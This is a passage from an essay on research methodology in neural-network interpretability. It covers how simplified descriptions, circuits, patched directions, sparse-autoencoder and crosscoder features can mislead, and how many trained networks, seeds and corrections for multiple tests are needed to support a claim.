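Sorscher and colleagues made a related argument in their reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They said the sweep had confirmed their theory because hexagonal grids appeared reliably where the theory predicted them and not elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the claim that networks develop grid cells when they both track position and have targets of a certain form, but it does not support the simpler claim that tracking position requires grid cells.

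If the form of the simulated place cells produces the grid, the model explains real grid cells only to the extent that the brain imposes similar conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it does not, because real place cells vary too much in size and shape. Testing whether the brain meets these conditions requires recordings from animals, since training more networks can only show which conditions produce grids.

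## Testing a simplified description of a trained network

A *simplified description* of a trained network leaves out most of the network and keeps only, for example, the main directions of its activations, a circuit, or the few SAE latents that are active on each input. Such a description can be wrong about the network it came from. This is a different risk from that of studying one small network, where the mechanism found may not recur in other networks.

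Researchers can test many simplified descriptions of a network by running them in place of the part they describe. They give the original and modified networks the same inputs and count how often the outputs match. A good description needs high agreement, but the result depends on the choice of inputs, and incompatible descriptions can all pass.

### Agreement on familiar and new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. They tested whether the models could predict the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back.

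Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second layer. Each position in a transformer produces a *query* and a *key*, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. They tried three simplifications:

- **Fewer dimensions.** Keep only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries, measured on 1,000 training strings.
- **Clusters.** Sort the keys and queries into clusters and replace each one with the centre of its cluster.
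- **One-hot attention.** Give all the attention to the single best-matching position. This needs no data.

The simplified transformer, with only four dimensions left, made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Studying only the simplified version would therefore have led a researcher to underestimate how well the original generalizes.

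The original network was about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training. An eight-dimensional version made broadly similar errors, but it did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. A version with one-hot attention matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified description can therefore make a network look better than it is, so researchers should measure the description's agreement with the original as well as its accuracy.

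Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and looked only at characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified and original models agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was small for spaces and keywords and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier. Cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current characters and predicting the character that followed it.

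Deeper nesting exposed a gap between the original and simplified networks on bracket strings, but produced no clear gap on Java code. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in human-written code help to predict the brackets. New data is therefore a useful check only if it makes the network rely on what the simplification may have removed. The original network should also still perform well on that data, because agreement between two failing models is little evidence of how the original succeeds.

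### Why the largest directions can miss a feature

Keeping the directions with the most variance assumes that variance reflects importance. Suppose a layer has two directions. An easy feature of the input sets the first to +3 or −3, a hard feature sets the second to +1 or −1, and the network needs both features to answer. The variances are 9 and 1, so keeping only the first direction preserves 90% of the variance but loses the hard feature completely. In the full network, the next layer can compensate for the second direction's smaller values by giving it a weight three times as large.

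In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show that training produces this kind of imbalance. They trained four-layer networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output.

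The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The variance it accounted for kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. In a plot of the two largest principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. A researcher looking at that plot could wrongly conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

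Networks usually learn easy features first, so learning order could explain the imbalance. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated on average across ten seeds, so order and difficulty both matter. In transformers, features that the network had to output earlier also tended to take up more variance. Some combinations of task, architecture and optimiser weakened or reversed the bias.

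Here the order of training changed an internal quantity, the share of variance that a feature takes up, while accuracy stayed the same. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods for breaking up activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which may differ from the features the model's own computations use.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that weakly represented features could explain the gaps they found, though they did not test this directly. A researcher can check for this by deleting the low-variance directions and seeing whether behaviour changes on familiar or new inputs. Ranking directions by the effect of deleting them is safer than ranking them by variance.

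### Many circuits for one small network

More than one description can agree perfectly with the same network. The network with two redundant units, described earlier, had two such explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many there can be in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

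They searched in two ways. First, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed every consistent way to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR.

The other search started from two algorithms. The first computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks whether both are true. The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. For each algorithm, Méloux and colleagues looked for units in the network that could hold its intermediate values. They then made matching changes to those values in the algorithm and the network, and required the two outputs to agree every time.

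| What they counted | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute the function alone | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Placements of the two algorithms that pass every intervention | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect placements, so the second search supported two different accounts of how the same network works, even though it used interventions rather than correlations.

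Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The number of explanations fell as networks had to learn more functions at once, up to about four, possibly because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

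The counts overstate the variety, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it is sufficient, not that the network needs it. Even so, the two algorithms still conflict. Preferring the smallest circuit would not resolve this conflict, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also see no good reason to reject an entirely different account just because it has one more unit.

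Méloux and colleagues accept that any of the 85 circuits may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But to support a claim that the network works in one particular way, a researcher has to test it against an alternative. The researcher can find one by repeating the search without some of the components in the first circuit, or by writing down a second algorithm, and then look for an input or intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. If there is none, the evidence supports only what the explanations have in common. Automated searches on large models add further uncertainty because the circuits they find can vary from run to run, as the next section describes.

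### Patching along a direction the network does not use

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. To patch along a single direction, given by a vector *v* of length 1, the researcher changes only how far the activations extend in that direction:

patched activations = *b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*)*v*

where *b* is the vector of activations in the run being changed and *a* is the vector from the other run. If the output switches to match the other run, it is natural to conclude that the network stores the relevant information along *v*.

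Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*.

The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Patching the third unit from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected.

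Patching along an equal mixture of the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the mixture turns that difference into activity in the second unit. Neither unit contributes to the output in ordinary runs.

#### The test in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, as it completed sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". The model has to predict the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal about which name comes first. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would reverse this signal in two places. One was the hidden units of the eighth layer's MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Earlier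 work had found this MLP unimportant for the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs that later layers read.

At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden activations are disconnected, because the next matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768. Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. The middle column below shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

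| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the entire MLP did not help. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. The search still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger than the original's. This result is hard to reconcile with the search having found something the MLP learned.

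#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how a network spreads information over many units. Activations usually vary along disconnected dimensions as well as connected ones, so a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part.

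Their example is the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they removed its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the test seemed to reject a genuine direction. But removing that part shortens the vector, and the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Restoring the length gives an output of 5. The same correction also gives 5 for the misleading mixture, because only one direction can affect the output of a single-output network. This small network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the network's labels are arbitrary, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the roles of the mixture and the third unit.

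Other objections in the reply are stronger. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP patch switched only 4.2% of the answers, which they would count as finding nothing. A patch can remove half of a very slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so three patches of this strength could together reverse the answer. The 46.7% is therefore a real effect, but it isn't evidence that this direction controls the answer.

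The dispute extended to factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had found directions in a larger GPT-2 that changed the facts it recalled, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, and had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a search with so many adjustable numbers will fit almost any single pair, and argue that researchers should fit the direction on many examples and test it on others. The conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), also suggests that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

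The two sides agree about GPT-2 Small more than readers might expect from the papers' titles. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream switched about 70% of the answers, and the best one in the MLP switched about 4%. Both groups therefore place the signal in the residual stream. They disagree about what to call a direction that changes the output by a route the network does not normally use. Such a direction may be useful for controlling the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model produced its ordinary answers. Anyone using a direction to explain those answers should patch the whole component as well as the direction, remove the direction's disconnected part, test on new examples, and repeat the search with random weights.

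### Features that appear only in a larger dictionary

Comparing an SAE with a random baseline tests whether training improved its dictionary, but not whether another well-trained dictionary would contain the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

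Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a smaller one. If the reconstruction of the activations improved, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had something similar, and the reconstruction now included it twice. They classed a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE's dictionary, because such latents usually improved the reconstruction.

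Lin and Liu summarise the result by saying that about a third of the larger SAE's features are absent from the smaller one. The share depends on which SAEs one compares. Between the two smallest, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents (43%) had no close match among the smaller one's 768. The share also depends on the cut-off for a close match, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data and set at 0.4 for another model.

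One of the unmatched latents responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE had therefore lost some information about that phrase, and the other unmatched latents showed a similar pattern on average. The absence of a latent for a concept in a small SAE is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept.

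A larger SAE dictionary can merge features as well as add missing ones. Suppose inputs vary in colour and shape, with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second description even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

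Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. The second SAE described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete, but it is good evidence that many latents are not basic units.

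Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A researcher making a claim about what a model represents should also report whether the feature remains intact at the other sizes. A feature that splits or merges in another dictionary may still help to predict or steer the model, but the number of such features does not show how many concepts the model has.

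### Features that seem new after chat training

The loss can mislead in the same way as the size. A *crosscoder* is an SAE that describes two models with one dictionary. Each latent has a single activation but two directions, one for each model. Researchers have used crosscoders to find what changes when a developer trains a *base* model, which only continues text, to act as a chatbot. If a latent's direction for the base model has zero length, they classify the latent as chat-only and may conclude that chat training created the concept.

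Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which were not specific to the chat model. The cause was the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

activation × (length of base direction + length of chat direction).

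The penalty can hide a direction that the base model has. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and stands for a concept with strength *s* in one of the models. The trained length *d* minimises (*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*, so *d* is *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8. If the same concept has strength 0.15 in the base model, its length there is zero, and it appears to exist only in the chat model.

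The penalty also does not discourage duplicate latents. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss, and so do two separate latents, one for each model. A concept common to both models can therefore appear as one base-only latent and one chat-only latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both latents pointing in exactly the same direction.

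To test each suspicious latent, they found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Many of the latents classed as chat-only had ratios like those of latents classed as shared.

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalise length. Under this rule, a duplicated concept uses two of those activations instead of one. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the ratio test. Both crosscoders had about 100 active latents per input, so a difference in sparsity does not explain the results.

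They also tested whether the latents affect behaviour by adding selected latents to the base model's activations, passing the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine words or word pieces measured, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the latents that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse.

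Overall fit would not have revealed that the standard crosscoder's latents were mislabelled. With all their latents included, the two crosscoders closed the same share of the gap, 78% over those early words and 59% over whole responses, so they captured the difference between the models about equally well. When Minder and colleagues ranked the standard crosscoder's latents by their ratios instead of their lengths, the top half did almost as well as the top half in the BatchTopK version.

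Researchers who report new features after training should therefore repeat the comparison with another loss, or measure directly whether the model contained the feature before training. Neither check shows that chat training created the concept, because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

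## Deciding how many networks are enough and what to report

The crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B contained thousands of latents, but they compared only one base model with one chat model. The latents are plenty of evidence about those two models, but only a single case of what chat training does in general, because one training run produced all the differences.

### Counting networks instead of neurons

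A statistical test should count *experimental units*, the smallest things that could each have received a different treatment. A learning rate applies to a whole training run, so in a study of learning rates, a thousand neurons from one network count as one unit. If researchers remove neurons one at a time from a single network and make a claim only about that network, the neurons are the units.

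Biologists call the mistake of treating repeated measurements of the same subject as independent *pseudoreplication*. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with ten measurements on each of two rats from a population whose true average is 50. Testing the correct hypothesis that the average is 50 gives a p-value of 0.00000027 if all 20 measurements are treated as independent, but 0.287 if each rat's measurements are averaged first, leaving two values. Measuring the same two rats again would add no information about other rats.

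The same arithmetic applies to neurons. With *k* networks and *m* neurons from each,

variance of the overall average = (variance between networks)/*k* + (variance within networks)/*km*

As an invented example, suppose that average selectivity varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that selectivity varies between neurons within a network with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over a thousand neurons from each of three networks gives a standard error of 0.018. Treating all 3,000 neurons as independent would give 0.0037, about a fifth of the correct value. Measuring ten times as many neurons in the same networks barely reduces the error, but measuring 100 neurons from each of 30 networks reduces it to 0.0066.

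Prompts also need careful counting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduces 670 rows of one measurement to 52 units. It also lists where its own analysis broke this rule.

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to be helpful, harmless or both, and compared how the activations changed. One run per objective was not enough for a permutation test, because their statistic adds up the differences between all three runs and so stays the same however the runs are relabelled. They therefore trained three of their four models from three seeds per objective. Nine runs can be sorted into three equal groups in 280 ways, so the p-value could be as low as 1/280, or about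 0.004.

### Perfect rankings by chance

Suppose someone trains three networks and finds that a new measure ranks them in the same order as their test errors. Three networks have six possible orders, so a measure unrelated to test error would match that order with probability 1/6. The probability is 1/*n*! for *n* networks.

| Networks | Chance for one meaningless measure | Expected successes among 40 | Chance of at least one success among 40 |
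|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 5 | 1/120 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 6 | 1/720 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 7 | 1/5,040 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that the 40 measures are independent. Real measures overlap, and several versions of sharpness will tend to succeed or fail together, so five related successes are weaker evidence than five independent ones. If the researcher would also have reported a perfectly reversed order, the chance that a single measure succeeds by luck doubles. Jiang and colleagues also tried more than 40 measures, but on 2,187 networks, where luck of this kind is negligible.

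Repeating the test on new networks removes most of the measures that passed by chance. Of the 6.7 measures that rank three networks perfectly by chance, about 1.1 will also rank three new ones perfectly, so chance alone predicts about one measure that passes both tests. About 0.2 will also pass on a third set of networks.

The alternative is to correct for the number of tests. With 40 measures, the Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% threshold to 0.00125. A perfect ranking of six networks has a p-value of 0.00139, which is slightly too high, so the researcher needs seven networks. Benjamini and Hochberg's less strict method, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites, limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It accepts the *k* smallest p-values if the *k*th smallest is at most 0.05*k*/40. With five networks, a perfect ranking has a p-value of 0.0083. If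 only one measure ranked the networks perfectly and no other result were significant, it would fail. If seven measures did, all seven would pass, because the threshold for the seventh is 0.00875. Both corrections must count every measure the researcher tried, including those later dropped.

Neither remedy touches confounding, since a measure that merely tracks the learning rate can succeed in every repeat.

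Comparing two training recipes calls for a different calculation. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation *s*, then an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 5% level takes about

16*s*²/*d*² seeds for each recipe.

If *s* is 0.5 percentage points, the formula gives 4 seeds for a difference of 1 point, 16 for half a point and 64 for a quarter of a point. It slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when that number is very small, and estimating *s* takes a few pilot runs.

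The results of random controls also depend on the seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads as a comparison, at first with only one random draw. Eight more draws showed that a large effect in one model came mostly from which heads happened to be drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control gives a large or unexpected effect, and accepts one otherwise. Researchers who follow this rule will check unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones. Using five draws every time would be fairer, and the extra draws require no retraining.

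### Four kinds of variation

Error bars usually describe only one kind of variation, so a paper should name the kind it measured.

| What varies | How to measure it | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Retrain with the same settings | The result belongs to one lucky run |
| Training setting | Change the optimiser or width and retrain | The result needs that particular recipe |
| Data sample | Resample or replace the inputs for the analysis | The result depends on a few inputs |
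| Analysis tool | Change the tool's seed or settings on the same network | The tool produced the result |

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured the first two. They trained language models of up to 124 million weights in 26 configurations, mostly with 50 seeds each, and matched every attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of the other networks. In one eight-layer network, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW barely changed the test loss but made heads in the deeper networks more alike across seeds. Whether a head recurs can therefore depend on the choice of optimizer.

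### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) kept the networks fixed and varied the data and the tool used to search for circuits. The networks were GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with about a billion weights each. The tasks were picking the right name in a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

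A circuit here is a set of *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Researchers can score an edge by replacing its signal with the one from an altered prompt and measuring the effect on the model's output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so they usually estimate this effect with *edge attribution patching*, which multiplies the difference in the signal by the slope of the output with respect to that signal. They then average the scores over a dataset and keep a small set of high-scoring edges.

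Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

They first made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed (a *bootstrap*). The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, ranging from 0.33 for one Llama model on years to 1 (complete overlap) for GPT-2 Small on verbs.

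Overlap was higher with freshly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80) than in the bootstrap (0.56). This is odd, since fresh data should vary at least as much as resampled data. The circuits also differed in quality. For one Llama model on the name task, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap but on only 15% with fresh datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than the sampling, so 0.56 does not measure sampling noise alone.

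Changing the tool's settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method on the chat-trained Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one. On the names task, the overlap fell to 0.071, which means a circuit of nine edges and a circuit of six had one edge in common. But every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so none was worth interpreting.

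The two circuits with the lowest overlap on years had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, an overlap of 0.086. This is partly because they differ in size, since the overlap would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. Six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, about 20%, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one of those six over another.

The tools did select roughly the same edges. Across 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 Small, only 464 edges appeared at all, and a few appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A researcher can describe those few edges with more confidence than any single circuit.

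Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Checking this takes little compute if the researcher stores the edge scores for each input, because each new sample then only requires averaging them again.

Larger components can be more stable than small ones. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits in a protein model with five seeds. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

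#### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

An SAE has its own training seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. Two SAEs trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features still had good automated descriptions, so a clear description does not show that another SAE would find the same feature.

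They also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, had started from the same seed. Another team had matched features between those SAEs on neighbouring layers, and the shared seed probably contributed to the match. Nobody could have detected this possible confounder from the collection alone.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. The features that nearly always reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Those that almost never reappeared mattered little individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every SAE, just as two maps can describe the same field with different axes. A claim about such a subspace is therefore safer than a claim about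 one of its unstable features.

### Language models trained from many seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training text.

Average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, as was the amount of grammatical information that probes could find. Most of the improvement came in the same stages of training. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden rises in loss and lower accuracy. Both were among the ten largest models, so someone who trained one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

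Individual answers were much less stable. On multiple-choice questions, two seeds of the same model agreed only moderately (about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An explanation of why one seed gave a particular answer may therefore not hold for the other, even if both have the same average accuracy.

Van der Wal and colleagues also report correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes for several measures taken during training, and conclude that small models are a good guide to larger ones. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because measures that rise during training will correlate across sizes whatever else differs. Another measure, how fast the representations change, would also correlate because it roughly follows the learning-rate schedule, which has the same shape at every size.

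Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used these models to study attention heads that attend to the previous word or word piece. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes he tested, but their position varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. A claim about when they form would therefore generalize across seeds, but one about their position might not.

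### When only one large model exists

Researchers outside a large company can't retrain its biggest model ten times, but they can limit their claim to that model and a stated kind of prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this approach, treating comparisons among a few models as descriptions of those models and generalizing across prompts instead. To do this, researchers need to draw prompts from a defined population and word each task in several ways.

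Researchers can also vary the tool's seed and settings, try a second method, and report only the findings that hold throughout. They can use smaller models of the same family to test a claim across training seeds, and Trott points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as open families that make such studies possible. Agreement among these models would support extending the claim within the family, but would give less support for extending it to other families, because models in one family usually share training data and design choices.

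If the claim concerns fine-tuning, repeating only that stage is often feasible. Malhotra and colleagues did so with three seeds on a model of 7 billion weights. Their runs show how much the results of fine-tuning vary when the starting model is the same, but not what would happen after a different pretraining run.

### Claims that a result could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and attractive pictures. They ask researchers to state hypotheses that could be proved wrong, to replace visual impressions with numbers, and to test any explanation meant for people on people. In one study they cite, saliency maps did not help people predict a model's answers.

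They show how to improve a hypothesis in steps. The claim that selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function makes no definite prediction. A better version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. The strongest version adds an alternative: if the network relies on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread over many neurons should lower accuracy more than removing the selective neurons. Both experiments still share the limits of removing units after training.

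A paper can also state the assumptions behind its causal claims. For activation patching, these include that the circuit contains every route by which the input affects the behaviour, and that patching does not open a dormant route. Lin and Liu's coders, who judged mainly by abstracts, found no section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers. The sample was small, and Lin and Liu chose it to cover the main methods.

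The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (0.26 on the scale where 0 is chance). Either 19 or 26 of the papers offered a performance score in place of an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. The audit is reasonable evidence that abstracts rarely state these assumptions, but weak evidence about what the full papers contain.

#### The cost to exploratory work

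Training a network from ten seeds takes ten times as much compute as training it from one, and requiring this in every study would push researchers towards small models. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and many useful hypotheses came from looking closely at one network. Lin and Liu acknowledge two further objections, that formal disclosure may be premature and that authors may fill the required section with boilerplate.

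The number of networks researchers train should depend on their claim. One network is enough to refute a universal statement, such as that every network that generalizes well is flat. Researchers can also report a pattern from one network if they call it exploratory and state how many measures, layers and settings they tried. Training more networks is worth the compute when researchers claim that a training recipe produces the pattern, or when others plan to rely on the pattern for a safety decision.

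### A checklist, filled in for class selectivity

The claim below is that image classifiers need class-selective units to be accurate. The answers come from the experiments that penalized selectivity during training.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Causal: lowering selectivity should lower accuracy |
| What result would refute it? | Usual accuracy with much lower selectivity |
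| Which networks does the evidence cover? | A few convolutional image classifiers |
| Can the measure change while the outputs stay the same? | Yes, if a constant is added to a unit's activations; a second measure, *d′*, avoids this |
| Which training settings could confound it? | Batch normalization, for one; the experiments held the settings fixed and changed only the penalty |
| What did the intervention change besides the quantity? | Training speed, and possibly other properties of the network |
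| Did the property move elsewhere? | Partly: combinations of units also became less selective, except near the output |
| What was the null comparison? | None for the penalty itself; a sham penalty of equal strength is still needed |
| What is the unit, and how many are there? | A trained network; 20 seeds for each penalty strength |
| How many versions did the researchers try? | Many penalty strengths, so the best one needs a fresh test |
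| Does the result recur? | Tolerance of low selectivity does; the 2-point gain in accuracy does not |
| Which assumption matters most? | That selectivity early in training is dispensable too; a strong penalty in the first epoch did harm |
| What wording does the evidence support? | "These classifiers can finish training with much less selectivity than usual and little or no loss of accuracy" |
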